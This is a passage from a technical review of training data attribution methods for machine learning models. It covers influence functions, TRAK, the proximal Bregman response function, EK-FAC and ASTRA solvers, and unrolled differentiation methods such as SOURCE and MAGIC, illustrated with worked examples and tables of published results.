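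Paying data owners in proportion to their scores is harder to justify, because projection shrinks large and small effects by different factors. Suppose a related example has a true effect of 9 and an unrelated one an effect of 1, so the fair split is 90 to 10. Under even curvature, keeping a quarter of the dimensions divides the related score by about 4 and the unrelated score by about 2, which changes the split to 82 to 18. Keeping only 1 per cent of the dimensions shrinks the scores to 0.09 and 0.1, so the owner of the unrelated example gets slightly more than half the money. Rescaling all the scores by a common factor would not help, since the split depends only on their ratio.

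### From preserved rankings to preserved separation

Tong and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2026 as *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*. The November 2026 version is called *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, and in its abstract they claim only that TRAK preserves the separation between highly and weakly influential examples. In the checklist at the end, they warn against overconfident decisions about data ownership or compensation, and stress that their results concern separation, "not exact ranking or exact monetary valuation".

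The new claim fits the evidence better. The earlier ranking test on shrunken photographs stopped after ALO, so it left out projection, the step that harms rankings most. Its lists shared about 70 to 79 per cent of their members with the true lists, which gives some support to a loose reading of "preserved rankings". The projected scores in the newer test are hard to reconcile with that reading, because their top ten shares less than half its members with the true top ten at $k = 900$ and about a third at $k = 450$.

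### Beyond a small convex model

All these experiments use models with a convex loss and fewer parameters than examples, so retraining can reach only one minimum. The CIFAR-10 model also fits its data badly, with a training accuracy of 40 per cent, so its loss has more curvature than that of a network that assigns its training labels probabilities near 1.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compares the steps one at a time on a real but tiny network, with eight layers of 16 units, trained on about 1,600 images of handwritten digits. The paper replaces the Hessian with a series of matrices that are easier to compute, ending with K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, and the LDS falls along the way. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which amounts to linearising the network, accounted for 72 per cent of the total fall after 10 epochs of training,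 19 per cent after 100 and 5 per cent after 1,000.

So linearisation may reduce accuracy only slightly for a well-trained network, which is more encouraging than the results for softmax regression. But Hong and colleagues linearised the separate class scores, whereas TRAK linearises the log-odds, which leaves out more curvature. They also evaluated the attribution scores with the LDS, which ignores scale. They did not test ALO or random projection, and they caution that the results may not carry over to larger models.

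For larger networks, most of the evidence compares whole methods rather than individual steps. The software library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a benchmark that runs influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and representer point selection on the same trained models. The models range from softmax regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9, a Music Transformer and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. According to the project page, *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution*, even the softmax regression has 7,840 parameters for 5,000 training examples, so none of the models meets the condition of having fewer parameters than examples.

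On the softmax regression, influence functions did best and TRAK with a single trained model did worse, as expected from the simulations. Influence functions can use the exact Hessian of such a model, while TRAK linearises the log-odds of ten classes and projects the gradients. The benchmark used projections to 512 and 2,048 dimensions. The larger is 26 per cent of the number of parameters, close to the fraction at which Tong and colleagues found the correct top candidate for only 26 of 100 queries. But the benchmark compares only final scores, and TRAK also drops the curvature weights $R$, so the results do not show which step made TRAK worse.

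The order changes on the larger networks, where only TRAK averaged over several trained models achieved an LDS clearly above zero. An approximation that does worse than influence functions on a linear model can evidently be the better choice on a network, where averaging also removes noise that was absent from the convex experiments.

However, no method in *dattri* predicted leave-one-out effects for a small fully connected network with about 110,000 parameters. On the same network, *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) reports that a later method has an LDS of 0.49 but a leave-one-out correlation of only 0.022, and both figures match or exceed those of the best earlier methods. Removing one of 5,000 images probably changes a prediction less than a new random initialisation does. Hong and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the leave-one-out error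 to randomness in initialisation and training. A correlation near zero could therefore reflect a noisy target as much as bad scores, and the chain of errors that Tong and colleagues measured in a convex model would be very hard to measure here.

The benchmark's ranking of methods also depends on their settings. Wang and colleagues reran several methods on models from the library and found that changing the training snapshot alone could change the LDS considerably. For the small network trained on digits, the snapshot after five epochs gave the best scores, but the same choice worked poorly for the ResNet-9. Training for longer sometimes lowered the LDS, which is puzzling for methods whose derivation assumes that training has finished.

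## When the trained network is not at a minimum

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the only minimum of the loss, which is almost never true of neural networks. In most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, violating this assumption caused a far larger mismatch with retraining than linearising the network or inverting its curvature did. The estimates still closely matched a well-defined quantity other than the effect of retraining.

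### Early stopping, many minima and bad curvature

Engineers often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, if training stops at 6 instead of 8, the influence estimate for removing the number 8 is $(6-8)/5 = -0.4$. Resuming training without the 8 moves the parameter to 8, a change of $+2$. All of that change comes from the extra training, because the other four numbers also have a mean of 8.

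A network can also have many minima. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples. The first example pulls $a+b$ towards 2, and the second pulls $a-b$ towards 0. The only minimum is $(1, 1)$. Without the second example, every point with $a+b=2$ is a minimum, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point. It stays at $(1, 1)$ if it resumes from there, but ends at $(-0.5, 2.5)$ if it restarts from initial weights of $(0, 3)$. For a query whose output is $a$, the effect of removing the second example is either 0 or $-1.5$, depending on where training starts. The influence function predicts 0, because the model fits the removed example exactly.

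The third problem is with the Hessian. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is then undefined. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, an inverse may exist, but the formula moves the parameters towards a maximum in that direction. Most methods avoid both problems by replacing the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. This makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates.

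### The fragility study

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the first large test of influence functions on deep networks, and the results were discouraging. They began with networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, using networks small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. They removed one training example at a time, resumed training from the trained weights, and compared the actual changes with the influence-function estimates.

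The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In the second case, the Hessian had no inverse until damping was added. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse with an iterative solver made little difference.

The table shows their Spearman correlations for larger image networks. Each correlation uses the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores.

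| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The correlations fell with depth on the digits, but weight decay helped less consistently, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10. With only 40 training images, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so small differences in the table mean little. The correlations also depended on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network.

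On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15. To find out why, Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data. The loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68, and they noted that such a change could mask the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about the influence estimates, because the measured "true" effects came mostly from longer training. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates.

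### An objective that the network already minimises

Bae and colleagues looked for a question that influence functions do answer well. They replaced the training objective with one that is at its minimum wherever training happened to stop. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_j D_j\big(f_j(\theta),\, f_j(\hat\theta)\big)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

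where $\hat\theta$ is now the point at which training stopped.

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. It measures them by the Bregman divergence,

$$D_j(y,\hat y)=\ell_j(y)-\ell_j(\hat y)-\ell_j'(\hat y)\,(y-\hat y)$$

which is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the current output $\hat y$. For the squared loss, this is half the squared change in the output. For the standard classification loss, the term has the same effect as replacing each label with the network's current probabilities. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, ordinary training rewards a rise to 0.9, while this term penalises it.

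The second term removes the example's effect on the parameters by favouring a higher loss on that example. The third term keeps the parameters close to their current values, and its strength $\lambda$ is the damping.

The first and third terms are never negative and are zero at $\hat\theta$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that $\hat\theta$ therefore minimises the objective when no example is removed, whether or not training has converged. The PBRF thus describes how this particular network would change if it stopped fitting one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to their current values.

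The damped influence estimate with the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact first-order answer to that question. The divergence has zero slope at the current outputs, so the network's curvature contributes nothing to the second derivative, which is $G+\lambda I$.

The table gives the quantities for the five numbers, with training stopped at 6 and no damping. The last column subtracts the change of $+2$ that further training on all five numbers would cause.

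| Number removed | Influence estimate | PBRF | Resumed training | Resumed training minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20 | −2.8 | −3.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The influence estimate is always four fifths of the PBRF change, as it is at the true minimum, but it is not a fixed fraction of the change from resumed training. The last column shows the leave-one-out effect at convergence, which also differs from the PBRF change.

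### Five gaps between retraining and the estimate

Bae and colleagues separated the difference between retraining and the influence estimate into five steps, each comparing two quantities that differ in one respect.

| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training without the example from the original random weights | Training without it from the trained weights |
| Proximity gap | Training from the trained weights | The same, with a penalty for moving away from them |
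| Non-convergence gap | Penalised training on the real labels | The PBRF |
| Linearisation error | The PBRF | The PBRF with the network replaced by its tangent and the loss by a quadratic |
| Solver error | The exact solution of that linearised problem | The result of an iterative solver |

They call the first three "gaps" because the two sides answer different questions, and only the last two "errors".

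For each network, they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen training examples, removing one at a time. Retraining from the original weights ran for 1.5 times the original number of epochs and kept the batches in the same order as far as possible to limit randomness. Each run from the trained weights lasted half the original number of epochs. They used LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang had used. The size of each step is the average distance between the outputs of the two resulting networks on the training data. Sizes can be compared within a row of the table but not between rows.

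| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
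| VGG13, digits | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In every neural network, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps were much larger than the two errors. For the transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five steps. Bae and colleagues had trained it for only ten epochs because it overfitted quickly.

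The tiny linearisation errors are consistent with the large ones that Tong and colleagues found for softmax regression. Removing one example changes the outputs very little, so an error of 0.001 could still be a large share of the effect. The decomposition also counts some of the linearisation error in the "non-convergence gap", because the PBRF ignores the curvature of the network's outputs just as linearisation does. In the earlier one-parameter example with 100 copies of each point, the model is exactly at its minimum, and removing one copy of the first point changes the parameter by $-0.0029$. The PBRF change without damping is $-0.0040$, and the decomposition would attribute the difference to non-convergence even though training has fully converged.

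Correlations are better evidence that influence estimates match the PBRF, since they don't depend on the size of the effect. The table gives Spearman correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on digits.

| Network | Retraining from original weights | Training from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
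| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removed examples, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so most of the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. The PBRF's advantage is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

A further test supports the idea that longer training hides the effect of removal. Bae and colleagues resumed training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracted one result from the other, as in the last column of the five-number table. Across four datasets, the Spearman correlation with influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.75 for this difference, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single resumed run and 0.71 to 0.88 for the PBRF.

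### Width, depth and training time

Bae and colleagues tested what affects the size of each step by varying a fully connected network trained on 10 per cent of the digits. Widening its layers from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearisation error, as the theory of wide networks predicts. Training for longer, up to 9,000 epochs, reduced the non-convergence gap. More weight decay reduced all five steps, consistent with Basu and colleagues' results on iris flowers.

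Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. The two studies also seem to disagree about width, but Basu and colleagues measured only the total mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. A wider network can be closer to its linear approximation and still have influence estimates that match retraining less well, if there are more minima that retraining could reach.

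The two studies also differ on whether the starting point matters. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and resuming from the trained weights gave similar parameters and correlations, but Bae and colleagues found that the starting point caused one of the largest gaps. Results from resumed training therefore can't substitute for results from retraining from scratch unless someone has checked that the two agree for the network in question.

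Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the calculation approximated its target more accurately, but that target was further from the result of retraining. Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

### When people want the retraining answer

The obvious objection to the PBRF is that many users want to know what would happen after retraining. A company deciding whether to license a dataset needs to know how good its model would be without that data. Knowing how the existing network would respond to a small local adjustment helps little with that decision.

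Bae and colleagues reply that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled or influential examples, rarely need exact retraining results. On a set of digits with some deliberately wrong labels, both the PBRF and influence functions helped to find the errors. They also argue that the effect of longer training is a nuisance to anyone who wants to know what one example does, so the PBRF can be more useful than naive retraining. This reply works for debugging, where a person only needs the scores to find the right examples, but it doesn't help the company with the dataset.

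The PBRF is also designed to stay close to the trained network. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect it to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They tested their estimates against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

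Researchers still test influence estimates against the PBRF because it requires much less computation than retraining and is less noisy. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, for example, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) test their group estimates only against the PBRF. Their method matches the PBRF better than the usual sum of influence scores does, but this does not show that their method predicts retraining better.

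### What EK-FAC approximates

The solver error arises because the damped Gauss-Newton matrix of a large network is too large to invert directly. LiSSA approximates the solution over thousands of small steps, while EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with an approximation that is easy to invert.

EK-FAC first ignores all interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 17 million weights, so its block would still contain 281 trillion numbers. To reduce this, EK-FAC treats the layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. The average of their products then becomes the product of two averages, and the block reduces to two matrices of 17 million numbers each.

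Suppose a layer has a single weight and we have two examples. The layer's squared input is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, and its squared output gradient is 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The true curvature is the average product, $(1\times9 + 9\times1)/2 = 9$. K-FAC, the older version, would use the product of the averages, $5 \times 5 = 25$. EK-FAC takes only the directions from the two small matrices and measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which gives 9 here. In a real layer the directions are approximate, so some error remains. Convolutional layers need two more assumptions about how gradients vary across an image.

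Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found it about as accurate as traditional iterative methods and orders of magnitude faster at computing inverse-Hessian-vector products.

### How ASTRA reduces the solver error

More computation does not make EK-FAC more accurate, because its error comes from its assumptions. LiSSA does approach the exact answer, but slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in a method called ASTRA. With $v_t$ as the estimate of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f_q$ after $t$ steps, and $P$ as EK-FAC's approximation to $G$, each step is

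$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)\,v_t - \nabla f_q\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping for $P$. The bracket measures how far the current estimate is from solving the problem, using products with the real matrix. EK-FAC's inverse then turns that error into a correction. The first estimate is simply EK-FAC's own answer.

Suppose the damped curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. A plain solver needs steps of about 1/1,000 to stay stable in the steep direction, so after 1,000 steps it has covered 63 per cent of the distance in the flat direction. If EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 1,200 and 0.8, its direct answer is 17 per cent too small in the steep direction and 25 per cent too large in the flat one. Four ASTRA steps with $\alpha = 1$ bring both errors below 0.1 per cent. Real problems need smaller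 steps because each product uses a random batch of the data, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

The tests covered fully connected networks, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2. With ASTRA, influence functions had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings using one trained network, and often reached 0.6 when averaged over several. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for the ResNet-9, where the LDS after averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This is probably because ASTRA does not rely on the extra assumptions that EK-FAC makes for convolutional layers. On clothing images, the more accurate inverse helped mainly after averaging over networks, which suggests that randomness in training was the main obstacle there.

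A further experiment tested how much the flat directions contribute by keeping only the part of the solution in directions with curvature above a threshold, which was lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001. On both image datasets, keeping only the steep directions gave a clearly lower LDS. As the plain solver ran, the steep directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged.

Stopping a solver early does harm that is easy to overlook, because it acts like extra damping. After $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, the result is roughly the exact solution with damping $\lambda + 1/(\alpha J)$ instead of $\lambda$. The extra damping mostly affects the flat directions. Some poor results for influence functions may come from an unfinished calculation more than from a flaw in the formula.

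These findings seem to conflict with the tiny solver errors that Bae and colleagues measured. But they ran LiSSA for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, repeated it five times and tuned it for each network. They also measured error as an absolute distance between outputs, which can be tiny even if the scores are in the wrong order.

The LDS results also answer the objection about retraining better than Bae and colleagues did. In the ASTRA tests, the true outputs came from networks retrained on random halves of the data, averaged over 10 to 100 runs per subset. A correlation of 0.6 with those averages means that a local formula still predicts a good part of the effect of removing large groups of examples and retraining, even when the networks violate its assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing a single example.

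### How the choice of counterfactual changes the verdict

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* advises researchers to separate the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn this into three choices: the behaviour to explain (such as the loss or the score of one class), the change to the data (such as removing an example or giving it more weight), and the training process that follows. Choosing between the PBRF and retraining is a choice of training process.

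Li and colleagues measured how much these choices matter using a penalised logistic regression on clothing images, trained to its only minimum, so that approximation error and multiple minima would not affect the results. They varied one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's coefficient |
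|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the best wrong class | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

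A coefficient of 0.043 means that the two rankings agree on about 52 per cent of pairs, barely more than chance. A method based on dot products of gradients, such as TracIn, can therefore give a ranking almost unrelated to that of an influence function, even if both are free of error. On a small convolutional network, even removing an example and slightly increasing its weight gave unrelated rankings, possibly because such a network has no single minimum to return to.

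The choice of behaviour can also determine which method looks better. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the training images mislabelled, then used attribution scores to find those images. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.2 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Behaviour explained | TracIn | Influence function |
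|---|---|---|
| Loss on correctly labelled images | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| Score of the correct class | 0.602 | 0.421 |
| Margin over the best wrong class | 0.468 | 0.587 |

Influence functions are clearly better at finding wrong labels when used to explain the loss, the most common choice, but worse when used to explain the score of the correct class. Retraining without the 10 per cent of images that TracIn rated most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn was used to explain the correct class's score, but by only 1.1 points when it was used to explain the loss.

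## Differentiating through the training run

An influence function treats the trained parameters as the minimum of a loss. Unrolled differentiation instead treats them as the output of a sequence of update steps whose formulas contain the data weights. It applies the chain rule to those steps to calculate the effect of a data weight on the final prediction, without assuming that training converged or that the loss has a single minimum.

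### The chain rule through each step

Step $t$ of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta_t$ and batch $B_t$, moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{j \in B_t} w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t)$$

A change in $w_i$ affects $\theta_{t+1}$ directly if example $i$ is in the batch. It also has an indirect effect, because earlier steps have already shifted $\theta_t$:

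$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw_i} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dw_i} - \eta_t\, g_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and the last term is present only when the batch contains example $i$. Computing this forwards takes a separate pass for each training example. Working backwards from one query covers all $n$ examples in a single pass. The recursion starts from $\Delta_T = \nabla f_q(\theta_T)$ after the last step and continues with

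$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$$

The vector $\Delta_t$ measures how much a small shift in the parameters at step $t$ would change the final output. For each example $i$ in its batch, step $t$ adds $-\eta_t\,\Delta_{t+1}^{\top} g_i(\theta_t)$ to that example's derivative. The predicted effect of removing the example is minus the sum of these terms over all the steps that used it.

Suppose the model that estimates the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 starts at 0 and takes two steps on all five numbers, with a learning rate of 0.1. The total gradient is $-40$ at the first step and $-20$ at the second, so the parameter moves to 4 and then to 6. The output is the parameter itself, so $\Delta_2 = 1$. At the second step, the number 20 has a gradient of $4 - 20 = -16$ and contributes $0.1 \times 16 = 1.6$. The Hessian is 5, so $\Delta_1 = 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the first step contributes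 $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 1.0$. The two contributions add up to a derivative of 2.6, so the predicted effect of removing the number 20 is $-2.6$.

| Number removed | Unrolled estimate | Same two steps without it | Influence estimate at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.24 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.8 | −0.88 | −0.4 |
| 20 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

The influence function has the wrong sign for 4, is ten times too large for 2, and matches the true effect for 20 only by coincidence. The unrolled estimates are close throughout, and their remaining errors come entirely from the expansion in the data weights. With many more steps, the two methods would agree, because each extra step halves the contribution of the earlier ones and the resulting series sums to the inverse Hessian.

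### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

The backward recursion needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order, and a large model has too many to store. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model previously used with exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters.

Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The steps of a segment then form a geometric series with a simple sum. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the example's gradient in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ (of the average loss) gets multiplied by

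$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

where an influence function would use $1/\sigma$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, the two factors are almost identical for a curvature of 1. For a curvature of 0.01 they are 9.5 and 100, because 100 steps are too few for training to get far in such a flat direction.

Each later segment multiplies the effect by a further $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. Another segment of the same length would remove nearly all of the effect in the steep direction but keep 90 per cent of it in the flat one. The effect of early examples therefore remains mainly in the flat directions.

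Bae and colleagues point out that the factor for one segment behaves approximately like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of training sets the damping, which otherwise has to be tuned.

Most of the SOURCE experiments used six saved checkpoints in three segments, with EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. With one trained network, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and influence functions on tasks from regression to language modelling. Its advantage was clearest where the usual assumptions fail. After only three epochs on partly corrupted data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well at estimating how the first dataset affected the final model when a network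 was trained on one dataset and then another. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages. However, the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply when only a single example was removed.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids SOURCE's approximations by recomputing the intermediate states. It uses the REPLAY algorithm, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. REPLAY divides the training run into segments and stores only the state at the start of each. It reruns a segment when the backward pass reaches it, dividing long segments in the same way. With ten segments at each level, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 30 stored states and four times the usual number of training steps. Every rerun must reproduce the original exactly, so the initial weights, data order and all other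 random choices must be fixed.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the images dropped, the average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instructions, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right magnitude without rescaling.

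MAGIC and the influence function both use a first-order expansion in the data weights. MAGIC does well on small random removals, so the expansion is evidently accurate for them. This suggests that most of the error in earlier methods came from approximating the derivative by linearising the network, projecting its gradients, simplifying its Hessian and assuming that training had reached a minimum.

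### Retraining noise and the comparison with TRAK

The second half of that argument has a weakness, because MAGIC and TRAK predict different things. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness in both the original run and the retrained ones, and ask how this particular model would have turned out with other data. They call this single-model attribution. TRAK estimates how a newly trained network would behave on average over random starting points and data orders. If $f(w)$ is the output after training with data weights $w$ and $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

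$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[f(w)]$$

The error of $\hat f$ splits into reducible error, which a perfect method would bring to zero, and retraining noise, which no choice of $\hat f$ can reduce. Fixing the randomness removes the noise for a method that differentiates through that same run. A method that estimates the average over runs still misses the effects specific to that run, which count as error in this test.

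The part of the scores that is specific to one run can be very large. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used MAGIC on small language models and compared the rankings of training examples between runs with different random seeds. The rank correlations were only 0.00 to 0.08. Suppose each run's scores are the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to that run. If two runs correlate at 0.08, the common part accounts for 8 per cent of the variance. A method that recovered the common part perfectly would correlate with a single run at $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28.

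That is close to the 0.25 that the earlier methods scored on ResNet-9. The two experiments differ too much to equate the numbers, but a low score in a single-run test doesn't prove that a method estimates the average badly.

The ASTRA tests are better evidence on this point because their target was an average over retrained networks. A more accurate inverse of the curvature matrix more than doubled the LDS for a ResNet-9, so approximating the derivative accounts for a good part of the error even when the target is an average. We can't tell from MAGIC's results alone how large that part is.

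Ilyas and Engstrom observe that averaging perfect single-model predictions would give perfect predictions of the average, but they did not average MAGIC's scores over many seeds and test them against averages of retrained networks. Such a test could take a lot of compute. If scores from different runs correlated at only 0.08, the average over 10 seeds would correlate at 0.68 with the part common to all runs, and the average over 50 seeds would correlate at 0.90. At three to five training runs per seed, 50 seeds would take 150 to 250 runs for each query.

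A user investigating a deployed model's mistake needs the answer for that model, while one planning to train a new model needs the average.

### Larger removals and training that is not smooth

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are dropped, at a rate that depends on the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test with other models. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases. These tests all removed random subsets. The effect of removing a coherent group could well be harder to predict, since the effects of its examples add up instead of partly cancelling.

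The derivative can predict the effect of even a small removal only if training is smooth in the data weights, meaning that a slight change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ordinary training often isn't smooth in this way. Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through standard training routines often gave infinite derivatives, and that the finite ones were rarely useful.

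They measure smoothness with three training runs: one on the original data, one after a small change to the data and one after twice that change. They then check whether each parameter moves in the same direction both times, giving more weight to parameters that move further. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that the response to the data is nearly linear. For a ResNet-9, four modifications made training smoother: a wider network, a different batch size, normalising activations before the nonlinearity instead of after, and scaling down the final layer's output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

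Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, can produce huge derivatives because it divides each parameter's step by the square root of $v$, a running average of the squared gradient. The derivative of $1/\sqrt v$ grows without bound as $v$ approaches zero. At $v = 10^{-12}$, its magnitude is $5 \times 10^{17}$. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom added $10^{-6}$ under the root, which reduces that to $5 \times 10^{8}$.

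A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the derivative then leaves out the effect of any data used in those steps. With or without this workaround, the user needs control of the training run, so they cannot apply MAGIC to a finished model whose training nobody can repeat exactly.

### Full runs fail where short windows work

The successful language-model tests were fine-tuning runs. Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models trained from scratch, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic. The models trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 held-out problems that required adding and then multiplying.

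Attribution through the full run of the smaller model failed. The vector $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step as the recursion went backwards. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 1.5, but over 30,518 steps it exceeds $10^{50}$, more than single-precision numbers can represent. Nearly 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Clipping $\Delta_t$ whenever it became too long made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets.

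Neither clipping the gradients during training nor switching to Muon, a newer optimiser, made full-run attribution stable. The resulting models solved 193 and 194 of the 200 problems respectively, compared with 189 for the ordinary recipe. Adding $10^{-4}$ or more under Adam's square root left a model that solved none, so there was no arithmetic skill to attribute.

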